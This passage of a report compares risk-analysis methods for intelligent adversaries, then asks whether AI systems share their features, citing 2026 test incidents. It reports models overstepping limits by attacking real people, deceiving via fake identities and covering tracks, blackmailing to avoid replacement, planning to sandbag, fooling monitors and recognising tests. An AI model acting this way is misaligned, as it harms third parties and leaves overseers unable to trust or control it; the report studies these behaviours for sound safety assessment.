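The decision tree's weakness is that it assumes the attacker always takes the best branch, however small its lead. If the analyst estimates that plan B has a 0.31 chance of success and plan A a 0.30 chance, the tree gives plan B a probability of 1, and a tiny error in either estimate would reverse that. One of the committee's appendices addresses this by drawing the uncertain values at random many times and counting how often each option comes out best, so that a close second still gets some of the probability. The tree also depends on the analyst knowing the group's options. The committee suggested checking these with red teams, people who play the terrorists and try to win. It thought this was a fairly cheap way to find what officials had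 overlooked, though it would not show them how to divide money between defences.

### Game theory

A decision tree has one decision-maker, whereas in game theory both sides make choices and each takes the other's reasoning into account. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own.

Suppose the group in the two-plan example wants to kill as many people as possible, can't research either plan and can't see the defender's preparations. The expected deaths are as follows.

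| Defence | Group uses plan A | Group uses plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy for A | 30,000 | 600,000 |
| Heavy for B | 300,000 | 60,000 |
| Light for both | 60,000 | 120,000 |

In equilibrium, both sides randomise, because in every cell of the table at least one side would do better by switching. For example, if the defender prepares lightly for both plans, the group prefers B. But against B, the defender would do better to prepare heavily for it, and then the group would prefer A. In the equilibrium, the defender prepares heavily for B with probability 0.2 and lightly for both with probability 0.8, and the group uses plan A with probability 0.2 and plan B with probability 0.8. Expected deaths are then 108,000 whichever plan the group uses. If the group could see the preparations, the defender's best option would be to prepare lightly for both, with 120,000 expected deaths, so secrecy reduces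 expected deaths by 12,000.

The National Research Council's committee thought governments could sometimes hide how well they would cope after an attack, but saw little point in doing so unless that knowledge would change which attack does the most damage.

Gerald Brown and two colleagues, Matthew Carlyle and Kevin Wood, wrote the committee's appendix on games in which the attacker sees the defences. The defender invests, the attacker observes the investment and picks an attack, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever the investment has paid for. If *d* is the defence, *a* the attack and *m* the emergency response, the defender solves

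min over *d* of max over *a* of [damage(*d*, *a*) − max over *m* of mitigation(*d*, *a*, *m*)]

The analyst enters the damage figures, budgets and technical limits for both sides, and the computer returns a list of investments. The three researchers had adapted military models for this purpose after September 11, 2001, and had built more than a hundred prototypes by the time of the report. They also proved that the 18 stages of the DHS tree could be collapsed into these three stages.

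Game theory can also explain why defenders fail to protect each other. In 1988, terrorists checked a bag with a bomb onto a flight from Malta, where security was minimal. Airline staff transferred the bag at Frankfurt and again at London, where they loaded it onto Pan Am Flight 103. Nobody inspected it at either airport, because staff at each assumed that staff in Malta had done so. When one participant's weak security can undo everyone else's precautions, each participant may decide that its own precautions aren't worth paying for, even though all would be safer if everyone invested.

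The main objection to game theory is that it assumes common knowledge. In the standard version, each side knows the other's goals and beliefs, knows that the other knows its own, and so on. A refined version allows each side to be one of several "types" with private goals, but both sides must still start from the same probabilities for those types. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, call this unrealistic for counterterrorism, where the participants try to conceal this information.

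Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, list further complaints. A game can have several equilibria and no rule for choosing between them, people in experiments often don't play as the theory prescribes, and the solutions tend to be pessimistic and expensive. The example shows how much a pessimistic solution can lose. If the group cares only about success, it will use plan B whatever the defender does. Heavy preparations for B would then hold the expected loss to 60,000 lives, while the equilibrium strategy leaves it at 108,000. Overestimating this group's ambition therefore raises the expected loss by 48,000 lives. However, the equilibrium strategy limits the expected loss to 108,000 even if the defenders have misjudged which plan the group prefers.

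### Adversarial risk analysis

Adversarial risk analysis is a Bayesian method that models an opponent's goals, beliefs and reasoning to predict the opponent's choices. The analyst advises only one side, usually the defender, and doesn't look for an equilibrium. The analyst expresses the defender's uncertainty about the attacker as probabilities and uses them to calculate the probability of each attack.

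Aleatory uncertainty is about how an attack would turn out, and epistemic uncertainty is about the attacker's goals, resources and beliefs. Banks and colleagues add a third kind, concept uncertainty, which is about how the attacker decides, for example by looking for an equilibrium, by habit or by tossing a coin.

Rios and Rios Insua show the whole procedure on an invented problem. DHS must decide whether to put undercover marshals on all flights over the United States. Terrorists must decide whether to try a hijacking, without knowing what DHS has decided. DHS thinks a hijacking would succeed with probability 0.1 if there are marshals and 0.8 if there are none. It scores the possible outcomes from 0 to 100, with a small penalty for the cost of marshals. DHS now lacks only the probability that terrorists will try a hijacking.

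DHS believes there is a 0.8 chance that it faces terrorists who try to predict its decision. To simulate their prediction, the computer draws random values for what they might believe about DHS's preferences and finds the decision DHS would make if they were right. It repeats this 10,000 times and uses the share of runs in which DHS deploys marshals as the basis for how strongly the terrorists expect them. It then draws values for how much the terrorists want a successful hijacking, how content they would be to do nothing, and what they think their chances are with and without marshals. For each draw, it checks whether hijacking or doing nothing has the higher expected value for them. They try to hijack an aircraft in 84 percent of the draws.

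The other possible group has a probability of 0.2. DHS does not know how these terrorists would analyse its decision, so it skips the first round of the simulation and assumes that they think marshals are likely. They attempt a hijacking in 39 percent of the draws. The overall probability of an attempt is 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.39, or 0.75. With that probability, deploying marshals has an expected score of 74.0, and not deploying them has an expected score of 45.9.

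The decision hardly depends on the exact value of 0.75, which looks more precise than anyone's knowledge of terrorists could justify. With DHS's scores, marshals are the better choice whenever the probability of an attempt is above about 0.31. The probability is above that level for both groups, so DHS can choose marshals without knowing which group it faces.

If a defender models an attacker who is also modelling the defender, the modelling could go on forever. Rios and Rios Insua stop at the level where the defender has no more information and treat every possible value there as equally likely. If changing that assumption changes the advice, the defender needs to find out more before relying on the advice. The chain may not need to be long in practice, since Banks and colleagues cite experiments in which people rarely reasoned more than two levels deep, except in highly structured games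 such as chess.

The same approach can produce an estimate for the two-plan example when the defender doesn't know whether the group will research plan B. Let *q* be the probability that the group can research plan B and does so. Going back to the group that cares only about success, the expected losses are:

Heavy for B: 60,000 + 120,000*q*

Light for both: 120,000 + 24,000*q*

The lines cross at *q* = 0.625, the level above which light preparations for both plans are better.

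An analyst could ask an expert for *q* directly, or use adversarial risk analysis to estimate it from the group's situation. Suppose the research requires using an informant at the target, which risks exposing the informant. Research would raise the group's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.72, a gain of 0.12. The defender doesn't know the smallest gain for which the group would take the risk, and considers all values from 0 to 0.16 equally likely. If the group had an informant, the probability that it would use them would then be 0.12/0.16, or 0.75. Multiplying this by the probability that the group has an informant gives *q*.

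| Probability that the group has an informant | *q* | Expected deaths, heavy for B | Expected deaths, light for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 96,000 | 127,200 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 132,000 | 134,400 |
| 0.9 | 0.675 | 141,000 | 136,200 |

The defender now has to judge whether the probability of an informant is above or below 0.83, which an intelligence agency might be able to investigate. A small error near that level does little harm, since the two defences have almost the same expected loss there. But if the defender makes a large error, such as putting the probability at 0.4 when the group is certain to research plan B, preparing heavily for B results in 36,000 more deaths than the alternative.

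The result also depends on how the analyst thinks attackers decide. An earlier method by Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Seth Guikema makes the probability of each attack proportional to its value to the attacker. For a group that can't do research, this would give plan A a probability of one third and plan B two thirds. Preparing lightly for both plans would then be better, with 100,000 expected deaths against 140,000. If the group always takes the better plan, heavy preparations for B are better. As Rios and Rios Insua point out in criticising the method, a rational attacker would take the best option every time, but real attackers may not be so consistent. *Defender‐Attacker Decision Tree Analysis to Combat Terrorism* (2016) drops the assumption that attackers maximise their expected utility. Adversarial risk analysis can use either view, or a mixture of the two, as long as the analyst says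 how likely each one is.

None of this helps an analyst who hasn't thought of the informant. That analyst would have a more elaborate model but would still set *q* to zero and prepare heavily for B, which is the mistake Brown and Cox described.

### Planning for the worst case

Brown and Cox recommended robust optimisation, which requires no estimate of *q*. For each defence, the defender finds the highest expected loss across the uncertainty set, then picks the defence for which that loss is smallest. If the set has only one member, this is the same as ordinary expected-loss analysis.

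If *q* could be anything from 0 to 1, the highest expected loss is 180,000 lives with heavy preparations for B and 144,000 with light preparations for both. The defender therefore prepares lightly for both, and the expected loss won't exceed 144,000 if the rest of the model is right.

Both losses rise with *q*, so the worst case is always at the top of the range. A defender who follows this rule therefore makes the same decision as one who is sure that *q* has the highest value in the range. Evidence that *q* can't be above 0.6 would reverse the decision, but evidence that it can't be below 0.5 would make no difference. People still have to agree on the top of the range, though that is often easier than agreeing on a single probability.

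A defender could also plan for the worst by minimising the greatest possible regret, where regret is the number of lives lost by not having chosen the better defence. If *q* is 1, heavy preparations for B lead to 36,000 more deaths than light preparations for both. If *q* is 0, the light preparations lead to 60,000 more. This defender would therefore prepare heavily for B, the opposite of what Brown and Cox's rule recommends. The two rules agree again if the group might be able to research both plans, because the greatest regret from preparing heavily for B then rises to 342,000 − 144,000, or 198,000 lives.

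Brown and Cox also wanted governments to spend less effort on guessing where terrorists will strike and more on making infrastructure resilient. Their example was the electricity grid, where the concern is whether losing one substation could black out a region, not whether somebody will attack it. An engineer can look for the most damaging set of failures that an attacker with given resources could cause, and then for the cheapest backup that would prevent the blackout. This analysis requires a model of the grid and an assumption about the attacker's resources, but no probability of attack.

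### Taking the attack as given

Conditional risk is the threat-vulnerability-consequence formula without the probability of attack. The National Research Council's committee thought this was the most meaningful way to compare biological, chemical and radioactive weapons, with the likelihood of attack added "when possible".

An analyst can rank defences without including the probability of attack. Suppose the group in the two-plan example has only a 1 in 50 chance of trying anything this decade. Both expected losses shrink by a factor of 50, so the crossing point stays at 0.625. This works only if the defences don't affect whether the group attacks. If only heavy preparations would deter it altogether, the two losses would no longer shrink by the same factor.

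A conditional estimate can show how likely somebody would have to think an attack is to justify spending on defence, though it can't show how much to spend overall. If a programme would save 60,000 lives in an attack, and the same money spent on hospitals would save 60 lives a year for certain, the programme is worth more when the chance of an attack is above 1 in 1,000 a year. Officials may be able to agree on whether the chance is above that threshold, even if they can't agree on a probability.

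Nuclear security rules also assume an attack, so operators don't have to estimate how likely one is. The NRC, which had left sabotage out of its 1975 study, defines a "design basis threat", a hypothetical attacking force that nuclear power stations must be able to defeat. The public version of the rule describes trained attackers who are willing to die, may have help from an insider and may bring a vehicle bomb, but the details are secret. The NRC tests the stations' guards with mock assaults.

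Probability still plays some part, because somebody must decide how strong the hypothetical force should be. For example, the NRC doesn't require power companies to defend against attack by an enemy state. That exclusion reflects a view about who is responsible for repelling an army, and probably also about how likely such an attack is. Using a single specified force also gives a misleadingly sharp result. A plant might reliably defeat that force but lose to a slightly larger one, and an attacker who learned the specification would know what force to bring. Analysts can reduce this problem by assessing the plant against increasingly strong attackers and reporting how quickly its defences begin to fail.

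### Opponents who already have access

*Insider threat modeling* (Joshi, Rios and Rios, 2019) applied adversarial risk analysis to insiders, such as employees who want to steal data or sabotage equipment. Insiders may hold passwords and keys to the most sensitive parts of an organisation, and they usually know its security measures. They may also want to stay hidden so that they can attack again. If investigators learn that someone has passed secrets to a competitor but can't identify them, better controls may not prevent the next leak.

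Joshi and colleagues represent this as a sequence in which the organisation installs its security measures, an insider observes them and decides whether and how to attack, and the organisation responds to whatever it discovers. One of their two models also includes whether the organisation identifies the attacker, and the other adds the organisation's culture and the possibility that it stops the attack before harm occurs.

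To solve this kind of model, the analyst again works backward, first finding the organisation's best response to each combination of security measures and attack outcome. The analyst then simulates the insider's decision separately for each set of security measures, drawing the insider's goals and beliefs at random. The measures can then be compared with their effects on the insider's behaviour taken into account, which was not possible with DHS's event tree because it lacked this simulation step.

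Security measures can backfire by damaging workplace culture. Employees who feel watched and distrusted may work around the rules, and resentment may lead more of them to attack. Suppose new monitoring cuts an insider's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.3, but resentment doubles the yearly chance that somebody attacks from 0.02 to 0.04. The yearly chance of a successful attack then rises from 0.010 to 0.012, although an assessor who looked only at vulnerability would conclude that the monitoring had reduced it.

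Good data for such a model are hard to find. Joshi and colleagues note that many organisations report insider attacks only when the law requires it. They add that many insider incidents are inadvertent, so an organisation has to prepare for careless employees as well as malicious ones. Ordinary PRA can deal with careless employees, since they don't plan around the defences, but an incident log may not show whether an employee was careless or malicious.

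### How the methods compare

Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, applied event trees, Bayesian networks, influence diagrams, decision trees, game theory and several combinations to the same problem of screening shipping containers for radioactive material. They compared each method's assumptions, the probabilities it needed, how much risk it estimated and what a manager could learn from it. They concluded that directly assigning a probability to each of the attacker's decisions is hard, especially because the attacker adapts to the screening. Adversarial risk analysis and the attacker-side models break that judgment into smaller ones, and their results show how the risk changes when the defences change.

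Parnell had helped to develop one of the winning methods, and the container problem was an illustration whose results could not be checked against real smuggling. The comparison is therefore evidence about which questions are easier for an analyst to answer, not about which method predicts attacks best. Smaller questions do seem easier. An analyst can more naturally judge whether a group has an informant than how likely it is to choose plan A, and has a better chance of finding evidence about the informant.

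All of these methods require the analyst either to know something about the opponent's goals, options and information or to plan for the worst. Planning for the worst reduces the need to know the opponent's goals, but the analyst must still know the options. For example, Brown and Cox's rule doesn't protect against a plan C that nobody put in the table.

The most recent broad judgment is a 2023 National Academies report on nuclear war and nuclear terrorism, which did not reject PRA for either. DHS already uses event trees to assess nuclear terrorism, and the National Nuclear Security Administration told the National Academies that splitting a scenario into acquiring, processing, assembling and using nuclear material shows where more intelligence would be most useful. But the report identifies listing scenarios and estimating their probabilities and consequences as major challenges for PRA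 of nuclear war.

The National Academies thought adversarial risk analysis would work best against a few opponents whose goals and abilities are fairly well known, such as North Korea threatening the United States, and would be hard to use against opportunistic terrorists. They noted that few people had applied it directly to complex problems. They also described a related Bayesian model of a conflict between the Philippine government and an armed group on the island of Mindanao. Its developers simulated three years of moves by both sides and compared the results with what actually happened, a check that the bioterrorism assessment never had.

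The National Academies concluded that when uncertainty is great and the budget is limited, estimates of how much each option would change the risk may be more useful than estimates of the total risk. They also expected risk analysis to work better on narrow questions than on broad ones. For example, the overall probability of nuclear war is very hard to estimate, but an analyst can find out how often a particular detector at a border crossing will miss a given amount of radiation.

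## Do AI systems share the features that make human adversaries hard to assess?

The methods built for intelligent adversaries take a lot of work and depend on guesses about what an opponent wants and knows. They are worth using on an AI system only if it resembles a human adversary in the ways that made event trees unreliable for terrorism. The critics' argument relied on five features of terrorists: they choose among options to reach a goal, act on information the assessor lacks, react to defences and to the assessment itself, can wait for a good moment, and respond to deterrence. An AI system could have only some of these features.

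When Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues wrote *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025), the only cases they knew of AI systems deceiving people were in simulated settings. Real cases were available to examine a year later.

### A test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. Each model had to work on its own over many steps to retrieve a protected piece of data. To measure the models' full capabilities, UK AISI gave them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

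UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 122 runs. In ten of them, a model went beyond its task and acted against real people or organisations, 19 times in all. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. It did so in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The remaining five models took no such actions in their combined 44 runs.

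In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It then created fake identities to press for approval. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task harder by ruling out the intended solution, but the model also went out of bounds in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

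Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated, so the attack might have been an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for UK AISI by replaying the run (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its working history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet.

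After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said when asked that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

### Choosing a route to a goal

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 turned to the software project after permitted methods had failed. A terrorist group does much the same when it finds guards at one target and moves on to another. UK AISI concluded that the model took these actions to complete its task, and that nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

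Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios to see whether the incident was a fluke. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
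| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The two models' zero attack rates don't mean the same thing. Judging by its written reasoning, Opus 5.5 usually held back because an attack would be harmful or outside its task. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so its attack rate might rise if the target were easier or the model more capable. A pump's failure rate, by contrast, doesn't depend on what else the pump could do. The National Research Council's advice to calculate the probability of a choice instead of asking experts for it also applies here.

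That calculation requires a goal, and in these cases the assessor set the task, so they know the goal better than any intelligence agency knows a terrorist's. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents, in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The assessment found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned task. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would commit sabotage while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They confirmed no sabotage, although two of the models often refused some of the work.

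There is some evidence on the other side. Kovařík and colleagues cite a test of Claude 4 Opus, a 2025 Anthropic model. The model resorted to blackmail 84 percent of the time when it expected another model to replace it. The scenario was invented, but the behaviour looks more like self-preservation than finishing a task.

Knowing the goal is also of limited use, because Mythos 5's answers about its situation were a poor guide to its actions. An analyst who built a decision tree from those answers would have included a strong reason for the model to stop, and would have wrongly predicted that it did. Järviniemi and colleagues found the same mismatch between answers and actions, to a lesser degree, in five of the six other models they tested with the replay.

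This premise carries over for the length of a task. The evidence for goals that an AI system pursues across tasks is much weaker.

### Information the assessor lacks

Brown and Cox's most damaging example was a group that secretly investigates its options before choosing. AI systems also investigate, and can learn things that the people running them don't know. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open and the models found it. One incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't discover it until August.

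Once Anthropic knew what to look for, though, it could search its own models' records. It scanned about 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other case of similar severity. No government has a complete log of what a terrorist group read and tried. A transcript also includes the model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought.

It is hard to know how far to believe that reasoning. In one of the four incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library while describing the internet around it as a simulation. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and the copies judged that 79 percent of it probably came from a real system. During the run, the model clearly labelled evidence as real in its written reasoning in only 1 percent of actions.

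Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the software maintainer was real, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think it probably comes from training that favours finishing the task, but they couldn't check this because they had no access to the training data.

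A monitor can fail by trusting a model's reasoning too much. Anthropic tested an automated monitor on its own incidents and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's account of a simulated environment.

The premise applies partly to AI systems. An assessor may not know what an AI system has found out while it is running, but can usually reconstruct it afterwards, which is often impossible with terrorists. It is harder to establish what the system has inferred about its own situation.

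### Reacting to defences and to tests

In the July incident, the model clearly reacted to defences. When somebody publicly challenged the malicious code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. XenoSpectrum reports that in five of eight other runs, Mythos 5 expected an AI system to review its code and tried to influence the reviewer. Anthropic (2026) describes a similar case outside testing, in which an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, to try to get the decision reversed.

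One model in the July test also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing what it had set up. Later agents found and used them. An assessor would have been wrong to treat the 122 runs as separate trials, much as DHS was wrong to assume that a second bioterrorist attack would resemble the first.

Reactions to the assessment are harder to prove. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce an early example from Claude 3.7, whose instructions implied that a high score in biology would prevent its release. Its reasoning first included a plan to give some wrong answers deliberately, and then the conclusion that the situation was probably a test of honesty. The model submitted correct answers. The behaviour the testers saw depended on the model's interpretation of the test's purpose.

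Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended, in only 2 percent of runs. The newer Anthropic models raised it much more often and attacked much less. XenoSpectrum describes a disagreement over why they attacked less. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while UK AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised the test.

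Anthropic's September assessment has some evidence for the training explanation. Adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on tests that the company had held back. But a model might recognise those tests as well. Both explanations could be partly right, and they lead to very different estimates of the risk in ordinary use.

In *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026) generated more than 1,000 scenarios covering seven categories of risk, including deception and the manipulation of safety tests. They gave these to 11 models that anyone can download, using prompts that never included words such as "test" or "benchmark". Each scenario had its own checklist, which covered both the visible answer and the written reasoning. The rate of detected risky behaviour ranged from 14 to 73 percent across the models. Newer generations had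 much lower rates than older ones, and Kumarage and colleagues suggest that newer models may increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated. Because the scenarios were designed to bring out bad behaviour, the rates do not estimate how often it occurs in normal work.

Awareness can also push a result the other way. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described the responses it was getting as fabricated in 89 percent of the 100-scenario runs. They were fabricated, and the model might have attacked less often if it had taken them for real. Its 32 percent attack rate could therefore be too high, while the figures for the newer Anthropic models could be too low. By contrast, Brown and Cox's attacker reads the defender's ranking and avoids whatever is at the top, which misleads the defender in a predictable direction.

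AI systems share the features that make human adversaries hard to assess. They have reacted to defences in real incidents, and they can recognise many tests, though how much that recognition changes their behaviour is still disputed.

### Waiting for a good moment

The 2026 incidents show little of the patience that Brown and Cox worried about. In its worst run, Mythos 5 was persistent rather than patient. It continued after a member of the public had exposed its code, and stopped only when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. The model that uploaded malicious software did have to wait for somebody to install it, but it had already started the attack rather than delaying it until the odds improved.

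A model can also have the same effect as a patient attacker without any copy of it waiting, if it behaves well under most conditions and badly under a few. Suppose people start a million runs of a model each day, and the conditions under which it misbehaves occur in one run in 100,000. About ten copies a day will meet those conditions. The developer's tests may never include them, in which case the developer sees a long clean record, as a defender does before a patient attacker strikes.

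Kovařík and colleagues describe testing as a game of this kind. An evaluator tests one copy of an AI system and decides whether to release it, and then another copy acts in the real world. If the system can tell the two situations apart, it can behave well in the first and do as it prefers in the second. Ordinary software has already done something like this. HP's printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but began to reject them after an update. The programmers had set the update to take effect several months later to make detection less likely.

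So far the premise applies to AI systems only in theory, since no incident described here shows an AI system postponing an attack until its chances were better. An assessor still can't treat a clean test record as evidence about conditions that the tests left out.

### Deterrence

The prospect of failure may lead a terrorist to give up, and fear of punishment may prevent an attack from starting. Several AI models showed something like the first response when they abandoned attacks because of practical obstacles, but the evidence includes nothing comparable to fear of punishment. The blackmail that Claude 4 Opus attempted when facing replacement suggests that threats might even do harm.

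AI systems are more likely than terrorists to follow instructions, but they don't do so reliably. Anthropic replayed the run in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software, inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder came immediately before its next step, the model stopped in 90 percent of replays. When three steps came in between, it stopped in 40 percent. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity outweighs an earlier instruction.

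Evidence of real harm had an even more uneven effect. At one point in the run, signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model's reasoning acknowledged that possibility from about 11 to 88 percent. The share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 percent. A single blunt statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, but in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

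This seems to conflict with UK AISI's replays, where 16 statements and hints made no difference. But the two teams replayed different incidents. They also put the information in different places: UK AISI added it to a summary of past work, while Anthropic put the blunt statement immediately before the model's next step. If momentum is the explanation, where the information appears could matter as much as its content.

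Other models respond to different cues. Claude Opus 4.7, which caused another of the four incidents, correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed the exercise included it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

This evidence suggests that deterrence in the usual sense doesn't apply to AI systems. A defender would do better to block the route, or to repeat the instruction close to the point where it matters, than to announce a penalty.

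### What an assessor can do with an AI system

An AI developer can return a model to the point where it made a decision and rerun it as many times as it likes, whereas an intelligence analyst sees each terrorist decision only once. Anthropic did this with the July incident, and Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays from one point in the run. Three other models did so in 0 to 13 percent of replays. The 83 percent figure is close to a frequency in Kaplan and Garrick's sense. It applies only to a run that has already reached that point, so it can be much higher than the rate at which Mythos 5 did anything out of bounds, which was nine runs in 43.

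Reruns can also correct a misleading impression left by a single run. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, an internal research model realised that its target was real and immediately stopped. An assessor who saw only that run would have concluded that the model stops once it realises a target is real. In most of the reruns it carried on, so the good outcome may have been luck.

Developers can also partly inspect a model's internal workings, although the results are harder to interpret than a pump's maintenance log. Anthropic used two tools to inspect Mythos 5. One translates internal activity into descriptions that sometimes contain fabricated content, and the other only scores single words. Together they provided weak evidence that Mythos 5's statements sometimes expressed more confidence than its internal state reflected.

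Developers can retrain an AI system, an option with no real counterpart in counterterrorism. In Anthropic's simulated version of the software-upload incident, Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful act in roughly 80 percent of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 percent. However, a retrained model is a different system, so its predecessor's record may no longer apply to it.

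Methods that model an opponent's goals and beliefs also assume that these stay stable long enough to be worth modelling. Anthropic paused the transcript of the software-upload run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to the plan, it acknowledged that they might in about 88 percent of answers. That figure later fell almost to zero, then jumped to about 40 percent after the model summarised its working history a second time. An analyst who estimated the model's "belief" at the start of the run would have been wrong for most of it.

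Copying also creates a problem, because all the copies may make the same mistake. Anthropic ran the Opus 4.7 exercise four times, and all four copies attacked the same real company. Suppose a business runs 1,000 copies of a model, each with a 1 percent chance of making a serious mistake today. If the mistakes are independent, about ten copies will make one, and at least one almost certainly will. If the mistakes all depend on the same misunderstanding, there is a 99 percent chance that no copy makes one and a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 do. The expected number of mistakes is ten in both cases, but Kaplan and Garrick's curve would be different for each.

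### Misleading tests without a plan

None of this requires an AI system to have intentions. Kovařík and colleagues point out that a system only needs to behave as if it were reasoning strategically, and that selection alone can produce such behaviour. For example, some weeds have evolved to look like crops because farmers pulled up the ones that looked different.

Software can evolve in the same way. In one experiment, researchers bred digital organisms and tried to remove those that copied themselves too fast by measuring each one's copying rate during tests. The survivors copied slowly during the tests and fast the rest of the time. In another, people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by rating its attempts. The hand learned to look as though it was grasping the object, which earned the same ratings as grasping it.

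Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate versions of a model. Of these, 900 break a certain rule both in tests and in use, 50 never break it, and 50 break it only in use. The developer discards every version that fails the test. The 100 that remain all have perfect test records, but half of them will break the rule in use. Discarding the versions that failed has raised the share that behave differently in tests from 5 percent to 50 percent.

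Choosing a version by its test results can mislead a developer even if no version behaves differently in tests than in use. Suppose each of 20 versions breaks the rule in 5 percent of runs, and the developer tests each one 50 times and plans to release one that has no violations. A single version has about an 8 percent chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is 80 percent. The developer would then release a model that had no violations in testing but still breaks the rule in 5 percent of runs.

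Training against a warning sign can have a similar result. Kovařík and colleagues cite an experiment in which OpenAI penalised its o3 model for showing deceptive reasoning. The model eventually stopped showing it but kept the bad behaviour. Anyone who then monitored the model by reading its written reasoning would have been worse off than before the training.

The remedy still depends on whether there is a plan. If selection alone produced the gap between behaviour in testing and in use, new tests that the developer has never used for selection should reveal it. But a system that reasons about its circumstances might recognise the new tests too.

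### Three kinds of case

After the July incident, UK AISI distinguished people who deliberately misuse AI models from capable agents that exceed their instructions. The second group needs a further division, because a system can exceed its instructions strategically or not, and different assessment methods suit each case.

When someone uses a model to plan or carry out an attack, the adversary is a person, so all five premises hold. The model changes what the attacker can do and how many people can do it. An assessor still has to consider the attacker's goals, secrecy and patience, and can test separately how much the model helps.

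**AI can be unpredictable without being strategic.** During an exercise, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the company had the same name as the fictional target and the model could reach it from the exercise. This looks like a mistake, closer to what the careless employees in Joshi and colleagues' work on insiders do than to what the malicious ones do. Ordinary PRA suits this kind of hazard better than it suits terrorism, because the system isn't trying to evade anyone. But its failure rate can still change with the task, many copies can fail together, and selection can make its test record look better than its actual reliability.

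An AI system **acts strategically** when it chooses its actions partly in view of how people or safeguards will respond. Its goal may be simply the task it was given. Mythos 5 acted strategically in the part of the July run where it invented supporters for its code and covered up what it had done. This doesn't show that the model had a long-term plan against its developer. A system with such a plan would be harder to assess, because it would have reasons to behave well in every test it recognised.

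The categories depend on behaviour, so the same model can fall into different ones on different days. One way to check for strategic behaviour is to rerun a case, changing only what the system can observe about who is watching. If its behaviour changes with the supervision, an assessor should treat it as strategic, regardless of its written reasoning. Anthropic tried a mild version of this on Mythos 5, telling it that a question about possible harm was private and that the people running the test would not read the answer. The share of answers that acknowledged possible harm rose from 13 to 27 percent. The test measured only what the model reported, so it does not show whether the model would also have acted differently.

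## Can failure probabilities be measured by testing an AI system?

If an AI system is unpredictable but not strategic, engineers can include it in an event tree much as they would a pump, provided they can estimate how often it fails. They have long assigned failure rates to the human operators of nuclear plants, whose mistakes are also hard to predict.

### Probabilities for human error

Human reliability analysis estimates the probability that a person will fail at a particular task. *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method*, developed for the NRC's plant models, separates failures to diagnose a problem from failures to carry out the right action. According to *SPAR-H*, a summary of the method, the starting probability of failure is 1 in 100 for a diagnosis and 1 in 1,000 for an action. The analyst then multiplies this probability by factors for eight conditions, including the time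 available, stress and the complexity of the task. Boring and Blackman, of the Idaho National Laboratory, write that these factors typically have settings for normal, degraded and severely degraded performance.

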